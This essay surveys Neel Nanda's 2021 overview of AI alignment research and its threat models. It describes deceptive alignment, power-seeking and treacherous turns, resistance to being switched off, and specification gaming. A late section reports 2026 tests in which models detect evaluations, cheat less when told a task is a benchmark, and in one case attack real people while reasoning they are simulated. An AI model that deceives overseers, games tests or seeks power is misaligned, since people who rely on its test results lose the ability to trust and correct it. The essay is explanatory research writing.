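# Neel Nanda's 2021 overview of AI alignment and how his views changed

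## The 2021 overview and its five kinds of alignment research

Neel Nanda is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. In December 2021, soon after joining the AI company Anthropic, he published *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, an introduction to research on making advanced AI safe. He later joined Google DeepMind and is the first author of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which the company's interpretability team explained a change of direction.

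Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition. When a reader suggested that Nanda define it at the top of the post, he instead added a note that he would use it for "the kind of powerful AI that we care about", and that readers who found this too vague could use the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's definition of "transformative AI". He wrote for people who already saw why AGI might cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and who wanted to know what alignment researchers did and why.

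### How Nanda wrote it, and why it stopped

The overview began as Nanda's capstone project in the first run of the AGI Safety Fellowship, a course that the researcher Richard Ngo organised. Nanda had been trying to get into alignment work and had found the field confusing, and he wrote up his understanding of it in a public document that grew to about 25,000 words. In the opening of this draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, he says he is an intern at DeepMind and has spent about 20 hours on the text and shown it to about 20 people. When the overview came out, he estimated that the whole sequence had taken about 70 hours, with feedback from over 30 people.

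The overview is a shortened, 4,000-word version of the draft. Nanda wrote that he had spent far too long polishing the full version, and that he would publish the short one immediately and try to finish the rest over Christmas, a section at a time. He published one more post, on threat models, and then added a note to the overview saying that the sequence "will likely be eternally incomplete". The draft is now labelled "Partially published, the rest abandoned, extremely out of date".

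The draft has no single date, so it is hard to tell exactly when Nanda held the views in it. He wrote the first page during his DeepMind internship, but a few pages later he mentions that he recently started work under Chris Olah, which was his job at Anthropic. The text still contains reminders to himself to add links and names. If an opinion appears only in the draft, he held it at some point while writing but may have dropped it before he published the overview.

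### Sorting research by its motivation

Nanda recommended several good existing surveys of the field, but he wanted his own overview to sort the research by people's reasons for doing it. Nobody has built AGI, so anyone trying to make it safe has to guess what it will be like and what will go wrong. Different guesses lead to very different work, so one researcher writes papers on decision theory while another trains a language model to summarise text. Nanda found the variety easier to follow once he treated all of it as answers to the question of what needs to be done to make the development of AGI safe. He counted five main types of answer.

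The first kind of research addresses a threat model, a specific story of how AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. The researcher identifies a problem that makes the story more likely and tries to solve it now. Nanda covered three such stories: an AGI that deceives its makers until it can seize power, AI systems that optimise measurable stand-ins for what people value, and breakdowns of cooperation in a world with many AGIs. Work on learning from human feedback is an example of this research. A programmer cannot write a formula for a good summary, but people can recognise one, and training on their judgements lets developers reward something better than a crude proxy.

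A second group pursues agendas to build safe AGI. They propose a specific way to build it, then test the proposal and look for its limits. In one such agenda, two AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Nanda admits in the draft that the distinction between this work and threat-model work is blurry. He says an agenda commits its backers to a particular path to AGI, whereas a technique developed against a threat model might be useful on many paths.

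Robustly good approaches don't depend on a specific story about AGI. The reasoning is that AGI will matter a great deal and nobody knows how it will arrive, but some work looks useful in most of the possible cases. Nanda put interpretability, forecasting and robustness in this category. Robustness is the study of systems that keep working on data unlike their training data. In the standard example, an image classifier labels a picture of a panda, with high confidence, as a gibbon after someone has altered textures too fine for a person to notice. A researcher can believe that such failures will matter in AGI without having a view on which one will be disastrous.

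Deconfusion research tries to clarify concepts such as intelligence, agency and values, on the view that researchers do not yet understand them well enough to build anything reliable on them. One of Nanda's favourite examples is Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on embedded agency at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Standard theory treats an agent as separate from its environment. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, for instance, has no representation of itself. But an AGI would be part of the world it reasoned about, and could modify itself or meet copies of itself, which standard theory does not handle. Nanda at first found this sort of research "ridiculously ambitious" and hard to check against results. Examples from mathematics helped change his mind, including probability theory, which made the idea of uncertainty precise.

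The last type is field-building, or getting capable people to work on the problem. Technical work can also help with this. For example, DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds gave outside researchers a set of small environments for testing safety ideas. Nanda thought, with caveats, that bringing in one researcher as capable as yourself is worth as much as your whole research career.

The robustly good approaches rest on a different style of argument from the threat models and agendas. Nanda described the difference using two terms from an essay on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A threat model or an agenda depends on sequence thinking, a chain of steps that must all hold. If a chain has five independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely, all five hold only about a third of the time. The case for interpretability or robustness depends on cluster thinking, in which many rough arguments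 support the same conclusion, so it can still hold if any one of them fails. Such a case is harder to criticise than a chain, where someone who disagrees can say which step fails. Nanda granted that the motivations behind robustly good work tend to be less rigorous, and that "robustly good" was only a rough heuristic, since the harms of such work could still outweigh its benefits.

Nanda treated the five categories as tentative. When a reader, Jamie Harris, asked whether others disagreed with them, Nanda answered that nobody had told him they were substantially wrong but that he expected people to find them "reasonable but controversial". He was unsure whether assistance games (the third agenda below) should count as an agenda or as a remedy for particular threat models, and whether learning from human feedback deserved its own category, since it made up a large fraction of alignment work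 at the time. By his account, the five types received unequal amounts of work, which the list does not show. He said that a lot of the safety work at industry labs went into aligning large language models, mostly with tools such as human feedback, and that it used a great deal of money and of engineers' and researchers' time. MIRI mostly did deconfusion, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley perhaps mostly assistance games, and most of the remaining areas were fairly small.

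### Three agendas for building safe AGI

Nanda described three agendas and warned that none was a complete plan. He thought of each as a set of confusions to explore and assumptions to test. In the draft, he also asked how each agenda would keep a system aligned once it became more capable than the people overseeing it.

With iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano hopes to reach high capability by repeatedly using imitation, which is safer than letting a system pursue a goal by any means. A system that learns to imitate someone is unlikely to reach a goal in a surprising way, but imitation alone will not take it far beyond the person it imitates. A system that may take any action towards a goal could go much further, but it is much harder to trust.

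Nanda's example is a personal assistant. Developers begin with a system that imitates a human assistant, somewhat below human level, and that they have good reason to think is aligned. They amplify it by giving a human assistant many copies of the system. To organise a conference, for example, the human splits the job into venue, travel and invitations, gives each part to a copy, and combines the results. The human with copies is slower and costs more than one copy, but can do more. Nanda expects this team to be safe because it consists only of a human and copies of a system already judged safe. The developers then do distillation, which means training a new system to imitate the team's output. The new system is cheap to run and more capable than the original, but a little less capable than the team, so the team can check it. In the next round, the human gets copies of the new system. Nanda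 describes the process as two steps forward and one step back, because each amplification adds capability and each distillation loses some of it.

Nanda judges the scheme by its ideal limit, in which distillation loses nothing and the rounds never end. The result is an infinite tree of people, each consulting others on the layer below. If that tree is aligned, a real system only has to stay aligned despite its imperfections. If the tree is not aligned, those imperfections would somehow have to make the real system aligned, which he considers close to hopeless.

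He found weak points in both halves of the argument. It was not clear to him that a tree of individually aligned people would itself be aligned, even if it were finite, and he thought it fair to question whether humans are aligned in the first place. The tree must also be able to solve whatever a less safely trained AGI could solve, which requires every problem, however complex, to break down into pieces that one person can handle in, say, five minutes. He first thought this claim, known as the factored cognition hypothesis, was obviously false. He became less sure on reflection, because it is hard to reason about what an unlimited number of small pieces could add up to. Even if the hypothesis is true, the training may cost too much or need too much human labour to compete with less careful methods. Nanda notes that Christiano himself did not expect the scheme to solve the whole problem.

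Geoffrey Irving proposed debate as a way to get true answers from systems that know more than their judges. A person cannot reliably reward a much cleverer system for telling the truth, because they can't tell a sophisticated falsehood from the truth. So developers train two systems to argue opposite sides of a question, assigned at random, and reward only the one that a human judge declares the winner. If the systems are equally matched and the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, the side with the truth should win. The method assumes that each debater picks its strongest reply at every turn, so the judge has to follow only one of the vast number of possible lines of argument.

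Debate depends on the truth being easier to argue for than falsehood. Nanda says this "seems pretty clearly false" of human debates, because the truth is often complicated and rhetoric often wins. He sees hope for AI debates because developers control the setting. They can choose careful judges or train AI ones. They can also cross-examine a debater by going back to a copy of it from earlier in the argument and asking what it meant by a claim, which makes it harder to shift the topic unnoticed. A practical advantage of debate is that researchers can test it with people in place of the AI systems. Beth Barnes had done so, and had found a number of problems and some solutions.

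In the draft, Nanda also raises a worry he had often heard, that amplification, debate and a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, are so alike that a fatal problem for one would probably be fatal for the others. He did not fully understand the claim and had not seen anyone defend it in public. If the claim is right, pursuing both amplification and debate gives less protection against failure than pursuing two independent approaches would.

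Assistance games come from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible*. Russell objects to the usual approach, in which a designer writes down an objective once, the machine maximises it, and any later correction is an add-on. A machine that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what these are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Because of this uncertainty, the machine can treat an operator reaching for the off switch as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, in which case being switched off serves its objective. In one technical version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the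 machine also assumes that the human is actively trying to teach it.

The difficulty with this agenda is inferring preferences from behaviour. Someone who makes a losing move at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. To tell which, researchers have to assume something about how rational people are, and people are biased and inconsistent. Nanda cites Stuart Armstrong's argument that even preferring the simplest explanation does not determine which values produced the behaviour. He adds that the agenda mostly concerns giving a system the right objective and does little about inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the objective it was trained on.

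### The missing agenda: corrigibility

The overview first introduced these as the "three agendas I consider most prominent". Koen Holtman, who has written papers on controlling AGI, objected in the comments that a list of prominent agendas should include corrigibility, the property of a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. He had also read the working draft, where Nanda more modestly described the three as those he knew most about and thought most worth a newcomer's time. Holtman thought that description was the accurate one. Nanda agreed and added it to the overview, along with a statement that the list was not meant to be comprehensive.

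Nanda conceded less about corrigibility itself. He included an agenda only if he understood it well enough to summarise it and could connect it with at least one researcher and some concrete work. He wrote that corrigibility failed the second test because he had seen it presented only as a goal, never as a full plan for producing corrigible systems. Holtman was surprised. He named MIRI, Christiano, Nick Bostrom and Russell as having addressed corrigibility, and cited his own papers as the most fully worked-out plans he knew of.

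Holtman was right about the researchers, since Nanda's own draft lists a post by Christiano on corrigibility among his favourite pieces of deconfusion. Holtman's evidence on whether anyone had a plan is mixed. He said that MIRI had given up on its 2015 plans, that Christiano expected corrigibility to emerge as a by-product of his own agenda, and that the kind of corrigibility Russell's method produces decays as the system learns more. Holtman's own papers are therefore the main counterexample, and Nanda allowed that he might have missed important work.

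### Four questions behind the disagreements

Nanda ended the overview with four "key considerations", beliefs about AI that seemed to him to cause most of the disagreement over what to work on. He phrased them as either-or questions for convenience, but thought a sensible person would spread their probability across the range of answers.

One question is whether AGI will be prosaic AI, the field's term for systems like current ones, only bigger and better. If so, researchers should work on aligning the most powerful systems they have. If some fundamental insight is still missing, the case is stronger for robustly good approaches, conceptual work and field-building. The draft gives an argument from Christiano for acting as though AGI will be prosaic even if the chance is about 10 per cent, because present work is most useful and most urgent in that case, and researchers can change course later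 if the assumption turns out to be false. Nanda was not convinced that this settles the matter, since field-building may need to start early.

Another is the sharpness of takeoff, or whether capabilities will rise smoothly to AGI or jump. Christiano makes the question precise by asking whether the world economy will double over four years before it doubles in a single year. (Nanda gives its usual doubling time as 20 to 40 years.) A smooth rise would probably bring warning shots, which are failures by systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and researchers could plan to use systems just short of AGI to help align AGI. A jump would leave little time to adapt. Nanda does not say which research a jump would favour, but presumably it would be whatever can be finished beforehand. Believers in a jump point to human intelligence, which appeared very abruptly by evolutionary standards. Those who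 disagree reply that evolution was not selecting for intelligence until fairly recently, while AI developers aim at it directly.

Nanda found the question of how hard alignment will be the vaguest of the four. Optimists still want people to work on the problem, and by "easy" they mean something like a 90 per cent chance that things go fine. They tend to favour engineering on current systems and to worry more about who controls AGI and how they use it. MIRI is among the strongest voices for the view that alignment is hard. People who hold this view tend to prefer deconfusion and theory, and to want capabilities research to slow down.

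The remaining question is timelines, or how long it will be until AGI, and this is where the most has changed since the overview. Short timelines favour engineering and empirical work on the strongest current systems. Long timelines favour theory, deconfusion and field-building, and someone who expects AGI to take more than 50 years might reasonably work on something else. When Nanda wrote the draft, the estimates he knew of ranged from under 10 years to over 100. His favourite source was a report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, who estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train a model as powerful as the human brain. He gives her median estimate as 30 years away, and adds that the framework matters more than the number.

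Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Eight months after the overview appeared, she moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

Forecast timelines at the end of 2026 are much shorter still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from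 35 to 65 per cent.

The group had already shortened its forecasts earlier in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August. Then the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

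These forecasts and Cotra's are about different events. An AI could outperform every expert for some time before the economy grew ten times faster, so part of the gap between 2050 and 2027 comes from the different definitions. The rest is still large enough to change which work is best under Nanda's scheme. One of his arguments for field-building was that the best safety work would come in the last five years or so before AGI, when people would know what they were dealing with, and that until then the task was to train as many researchers as possible. On the AI Futures Project's dates, those five years began not long after he published the overview. The same dates leave little time for the ten-year academic career he gave as an example of a plan for long timelines, and they favour empirical work on existing models.

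## The threat models and the objections to them

Nanda's second and last published post describes the ways he thought AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. He liked working from specific stories because research on a technology that does not exist yet easily loses focus, and even a flawed story helps guide it. But extra detail makes a story more convincing while making it less likely to be true, so he reduced each story to a short set of assumptions where he could.

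### Power-seeking AI

The oldest case comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, developers build an AGI that pursues a goal, but they cannot set that goal precisely because their techniques are crude and human values are complicated and differ between people. The system's goal therefore differs at least slightly from the one they intended. Whatever the goal is, power, resources and not being switched off will probably help to achieve it, so the system has a reason to acquire them. Since it plans better than people do, they cannot reliably foresee or block its plans. It might, for example, behave perfectly and pass every test until it has enough influence to take over, which is known as a treacherous turn. Nanda called the whole threat model "treacherous turn" in his draft, but published it under the broader name "power-seeking AI".

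Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), had recently turned the case into an argument with six premises. Nanda borrowed from a summary of that report to list four assumptions that might be enough for the danger to arise:

- The system outperforms the best humans at some important tasks, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. A system no better than a typical person probably could not outwit attempts to control it.
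- It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did not do this, so Nanda was "not very scared of it".
- It understands what it would gain from having power over people and the real world. Some researchers had proposed building an AI that was good only at technical subjects and knew little about human psychology, partly to avoid this.
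- In some situations, its objectives give it an incentive to gain power against people's wishes.

Only the last assumption describes a fault. Ideally, an aligned AGI would meet the other three and be very useful because of them.

The remark about GPT-3 is out of date. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers are increasingly deploying AI systems as agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy.

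Nanda found the case "fairly persuasive" and thought it had been treated far more rigorously than the others. He mainly doubted the older picture of AGI as an expected utility maximiser, a system that assigns a number to every possible outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected score. He doubted that this described modern AI systems or humans. This objection weakens the four assumptions less than it weakens the older picture, because a system can plan and have reasons to seek power without maximising anything so consistently.

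He also doubted the old idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a system that reaches human level edits its own source code, gets better at editing it, and quickly becomes vastly superhuman. Training a neural network takes a lot of time and computing power, so he thought a sudden jump was less likely. But AI can also speed up progress by helping with the research that produces the next AI. Nanda's objection does not rule this out, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up refers to this kind of help.

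Some of the research he listed under this threat model tries to build systems that do not pursue a goal to the extreme. Jessica Taylor's quantilisers, for instance, look for the best action that does not stray too far from what a human would do. Another idea is to give a system a goal that covers only the next minute, which leaves no time for large plans.

### Inner misalignment

In the usual power-seeking story, developers fail to specify the right goal. Inner misalignment could cause the same trouble even if they specified it perfectly, because the trained system might pursue a different one. Nanda explains this with an analogy to evolution, which selects organisms that reproduce well but produced humans who pursue goals of their own, such as food, status and pleasure. Pursuing these goals led to many descendants in the environment where humans evolved. People today pursue much the same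 goals but use birth control, so they are misaligned by evolution's standard.

In the field's vocabulary, evolution is the base optimiser, and reproductive success is its base objective. Humans are mesa-optimisers, optimisers produced by another optimisation process, and the goals they pursue are mesa-objectives. For a neural network, the base optimiser is the training algorithm, which adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score on the training data, and that score is the base objective. Training depends only on the network's performance, and many different mesa-objectives could produce the same performance. Developers therefore have to both choose a base objective that reflects human values (outer alignment) and make the mesa-objective match it (inner alignment).

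A mismatch can take two forms. In proxy alignment, the system pursues a goal that correlated with the base objective during training but doesn't elsewhere, as happened with humans. In deceptive alignment, the system has learned the base objective and performs well on it during training to serve a different goal, which it pursues once deployed. Nanda thought developers could probably notice proxy alignment by running the system in many simulated environments. Deceptive alignment worried him more, because a system that can detect that it is in training has a reason to behave well there.

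Researchers disagreed about what counts as an optimiser, so Nanda also gave a description that avoids the word. When developers move a trained system to a new environment, they can ask separately whether it is still capable and whether it still pursues the intended objective. If its capabilities fail, it does nothing purposeful, and if its capabilities and objective both carry over, it does what the developers wanted. The dangerous case is a system that remains capable but pursues the wrong objective, because causing an existential catastrophe is hard and would probably take planning.

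In the published post, Nanda reduced the concern to four steps and said how confident he was in each. The first is that many sets of parameters give similarly good performance, which he thought trivially true. The second is that some of these sets implement importantly different algorithms, which he thought less obvious but plausible. The third is that some of those algorithms could have a misaligned objective and still do well in training, which he found plausible in theory. The fourth is that training is likely to produce such an algorithm in practice, which he called "a total unknown". It might be very unlikely, because a network would have to realise it was in training and understand the world well enough to deceive its trainers. It might instead be very likely, if difficult tasks require that understanding anyway and most goals a network could end up with give it a reason to deceive.

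Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, added an argument for the pessimistic side in a comment on the post. Making a deceptive network slightly less deceptive would lead it to act more on its real goal and score worse, so training would not push it out of deception. If this is right, deception needs to arise only once during training to persist.

Nanda called the inner misalignment threat model "incredibly compelling" and said it was a major reason he chose to work on interpretability. If good behaviour is compatible with several objectives, researchers need a way to see how a network produces it. He was less convinced by detailed accounts of what a mesa-optimiser would be like, and he doubted that neural networks would ever act like expected utility maximisers.

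### You get what you measure

The next threat model comes from the first part of Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*. AI systems are good at maximising simple rewards, such as the score in a video game, and much worse at pursuing complicated ones. Nanda says "simple" here roughly means easy to measure, so developers can give the system many samples of the reward during training. As AI takes on a larger role in the economy, people will want it to pursue complicated goals but will have to settle for measurable proxies, whose flaws matter more the harder a system optimises them. Gross domestic product, for example, is a decent proxy for prosperity but leaves out life satisfaction.

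Companies already maximise profit, which is a poor proxy for the good of society, and this has not caused an existential catastrophe. Nanda's explanation is that people notice the flaws and correct them, for example with laws and taxes on pollution. He gives three reasons why correction might fail with AI:

- Pace. Governments already struggle to regulate drones and social media, and AI may change faster.
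- Comprehensibility. People took a long time to accept that smoking causes lung cancer, because the evidence was noisy and the harm came decades later. The harm from an AI system that nobody understands could be just as hard to establish.
- Lock-in. The harm from fossil fuels is clear, but economies depend on them so heavily that replacing them is very difficult. They could come to depend on AI in the same way.

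Nanda thought that a misplaced focus on metrics was already doing harm and that AI would plausibly make the harm significantly worse, but he found it "highly unclear" that this was an existential risk. AI systems might ruin the atmosphere or the water supply, permanently lock in mediocre values, or do damage that people eventually repair. The COVID-19 pandemic had made him take such outcomes more seriously, because he saw governments fail to correct what he considered obvious errors.

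He also mentions a survey in which AI researchers narrowly rated this the most plausible threat model. This is weak support, because elsewhere in the draft Nanda says that opinions in the survey were often polarised and that its five threat models were rated equally plausible on average. Shimi gave the result little weight because this story resembles ordinary life more than the power-seeking one does, which may be enough to make it seem more plausible.

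The main research aimed at countering this threat model was learning from human feedback. In one experiment, researchers taught a simulated body to do a backflip using feedback equivalent to about 900 yes-or-no answers. They trained a second model to predict people's judgements, so people didn't have to judge every attempt. But the predicted judgements are still a proxy. When OpenAI used this method to train a system to summarise text, optimising the predictions too hard produced garbage. OpenAI got good summaries by keeping the system close to a version known to be acceptable. People's actual judgements have flaws too, and a system that knows better than its judges may earn more reward by agreeing with their mistakes.

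### Coordination failures

Nanda was least confident about the last threat model, which he associated with Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Allan Dafoe. They hold that cooperation is valuable but unstable, because each party often gains by breaking an agreement and leaving others to suffer the consequences. Institutions and norms keep this under control, but they took a long time to develop, and AI could change the world faster than people can build new ones. AI could also give power to actors who have never had it, and laws made for humans may not work on a system that can copy itself.

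Critch and Krueger divide the problem by how many operators (people or organisations) give instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. With one operator and one AI, the task is to make the system do what its operator wants, which is what alignment usually means. If one operator uses many AIs, each can behave sensibly while the group produces a bad result. If many operators share one AI, they first have to settle what it should do when they disagree. Having many operators and many AIs combines these difficulties.

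Nanda noted that this fuller problem involves a big conceptual shift, and in the published post he argued that researchers were likely to neglect it, because nobody is clearly responsible for how everyone's systems interact, whereas a company that builds AGI is clearly responsible for making it obey its operator. There may also be little time between the two problems. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever can train an AGI can probably run many copies straight away.

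In this story, humans could go extinct without any AI wanting to harm them. Each actor might care somewhat about the damage it does but still find its actions worthwhile because most of the harm falls on others, as when countries burn fossil fuels. Humans, unlike machines, need a fairly narrow range of temperatures and a particular atmosphere, so the accumulated damage could kill people while the machines kept running. Critch also describes a "production web", an automated economy that keeps growing but no longer benefits people or makes sense to them. Nanda did not find any particular version very compelling, but he thought it plausible that coordination failures could lead to extremely bad outcomes.

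### Objections from readers

A reader called Mau argued that "you get what you measure" is not a separate threat, because it becomes existential only if the AI seeks power. Mau wrote that Nanda's discussion of lock-in explains why people might become unable to give up AI, but not why they would be unable to fix it. For example, banning social media would be very hard, but YouTube changed its recommendation system from one that maximised clicks to one that also learned from human feedback. Mau then went through five lock-in mechanisms from an essay by Sam Clarke that Nanda had recommended. Mau argued that one of them, in which AI systems resist people's attempts to regain influence, involves power-seeking, and that another, in which companies controlling AI act on bad values, is a problem with the companies rather than with alignment. Mau saw no reason why short-term incentives or honest uncertainty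 about what is going wrong should get much worse over time. On the worry about dependence, Mau repeated that being unable to give up AI does not mean being unable to fix it.

A second commenter agreed, calling power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in". They saw the rest of the measurement problem as a missed opportunity to improve things like governance, and took a similar view of coordination. Christiano's essay also supports Mau's reading. Christiano writes that attempts to fix the problem eventually meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals", which sounds a lot like power-seeking.

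Mau's objection succeeds against the post as written, since Nanda gives no clear path from bad proxies to a permanent catastrophe that doesn't involve power-seeking. Such a path could still exist. The YouTube example works because people could see what was wrong and could still change it, and two of Nanda's three factors, pace and comprehensibility, are reasons to doubt that this will always be so. The category may also be worth keeping because Nanda was sorting research by its motivation, and worrying about bad proxies leads people to work on human feedback, whereas worrying about hidden goals led him to interpretability.

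In a comment on the overview, a reader also asked why coordination failures belonged in alignment if they could happen even when every AI was aligned with its user. Nanda replied that this might be a disagreement about semantics. He saw his job as reducing existential risk through technical research, including work to help AIs cooperate. The reader agreed that the dispute was mostly about words but preferred a narrower use of "alignment". Nanda's reply justifies including the research, but it doesn't explain more clearly how coordination failures would lead to extinction.

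Shimi's broadest objection was that Nanda had left out different models of how developers might build AGI, such as Steve Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI. The omission seemed to Shimi inconsistent with the aim of mapping the whole field. The overview does ask whether AGI will resemble current systems, but the threat-models post mostly doesn't connect its stories to the answer, which is a gap because the answer affects which stories apply. For example, inner misalignment, as Shimi pointed out, is essentially the power-seeking argument for an AI found by a training process rather than programmed by hand.

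Shimi also objected to Nanda's criticism that the power-seeking case assumes all goals lead to trouble, since Bostrom had claimed this only of most goals. An AI that wanted to die as quickly as possible, for instance, would have no use for power. Shimi was right, and the correction makes the case slightly stronger than Nanda had made it look.

### Models that suspect a test

According to Nanda's draft, developers who want to notice deceptive alignment have to make the system believe that its training is over. In 2021 this was a problem for the future, but by late 2026 leading models often consider that they might be in a test. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The model may have concluded that it was being tested in fewer runs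 than that. The AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Anthropic used a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored whether the model had internally treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a substantive choice. This was so in 43 per cent of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

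Other companies' models show the same trend. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributed the finding to Neo Research and listed Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

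There is some evidence that awareness of a test can change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice called the results very tentative.

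The effect makes good test results harder to interpret. After Mythos 5 behaved badly in an AISI evaluation, newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

However, models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In a July 2026 evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real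 people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

These findings are relevant to the step in Nanda's argument that he called a total unknown. He thought deception might be very unlikely, partly because a network would find it hard to realise that it was in training. That reason is now weaker, because current models are quite good at recognising tests, which is a similar ability. The findings do not show that any of these models is deceptively aligned, which would also require it to behave well in order to protect some other goal. Fable 5.2 may have cheated less simply because the added line implied that cheating was unwelcome.

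## Use as an introduction and Nanda's later advice to newcomers

Nanda wrote the overview partly for people who had read about alignment but did no research on it. One such reader, Jamie Harris, had read books by Russell and Bostrom and plenty of other introductory material, but "wouldn't have been able to distinguish these separate strands", and called the post "very helpful de-confusion". Nanda replied that this was part of his aim. Another reader made flashcards of the five types of research, the threat models and the agendas.

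### Later surveys of the field

A two-part introduction to AI risk, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, used Nanda's scheme with few changes. Its writers wanted categories that explained why researchers expected their work to help, and they reused his short descriptions of the five types almost word for word. They added AI governance as a sixth type. Nanda had been unsure where learning from human feedback belonged, and they listed it as a separate agenda alongside amplification, debate and assistance games. They recommended Thomas Larsen's survey instead for readers who already knew the field.

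Larsen wrote *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) with Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who later worked on the AI Futures Project's timelines. They put Nanda's overview first in their list of earlier surveys, but thought that no good source yet explained who was doing what and why. They sorted the field by organisation and researcher, in 24 entries that give the problem each group works on, its approach and its size.

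Their survey covers some things that Nanda's does not. When Harris asked how resources were divided among the approaches, Nanda could give only a rough impression. Larsen and Lifland give headcounts, such as 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI (compared with 100 people working on capabilities) and 11 research staff at MIRI. They also include Steve Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI, which Adam Shimi had said was missing from Nanda's posts. They give their opinions of each approach as well. Larsen, for example, doubted that Anthropic's interpretability research would scale up to AGI.

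Sorting by organisation scatters work on the same problem. OpenAI, DeepMind and the research company Ought were all working on how to oversee systems that people cannot easily check, but they have separate entries, so a newcomer has to notice the connection. Later reviews combine the two methods. For each live research agenda, they give a short summary, a theory of how the work would help and the names of some people doing it.

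### Google DeepMind's 2025 approach

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AGI from severely harming humanity. Nanda is one of 23 core contributors, so the scheme is not his own. It groups risks by the kind of measure that would reduce them, which depends largely on who, if anyone, means to do harm:

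- Misuse. A user deliberately has the AI do something harmful that its developer does not want.
- Misalignment. The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer does not want.
- Mistakes. The AI does not realise that it will cause harm. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks. The harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

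Shah and colleagues say that these areas overlap and do not cover everything. They discuss only misuse and misalignment in detail. Nanda did not include misuse among his threat models in 2021, and mentioned it mainly as a worry of people who expect alignment to be easy. He did include coordination failures, which mostly fall under structural risks in the new scheme. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create.

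The other threat models from 2021 reappear as parts of a single account. Shah and colleagues name two sources of misalignment. In specification gaming, the system exploits a flaw in its reward or training data, much as in "you get what you measure". In goal misgeneralisation, it learns an unintended goal that also fits the training data, which is close to inner misalignment. Combined with growing capabilities, the two can produce deceptive alignment, the risk that worries Shah and colleagues most.

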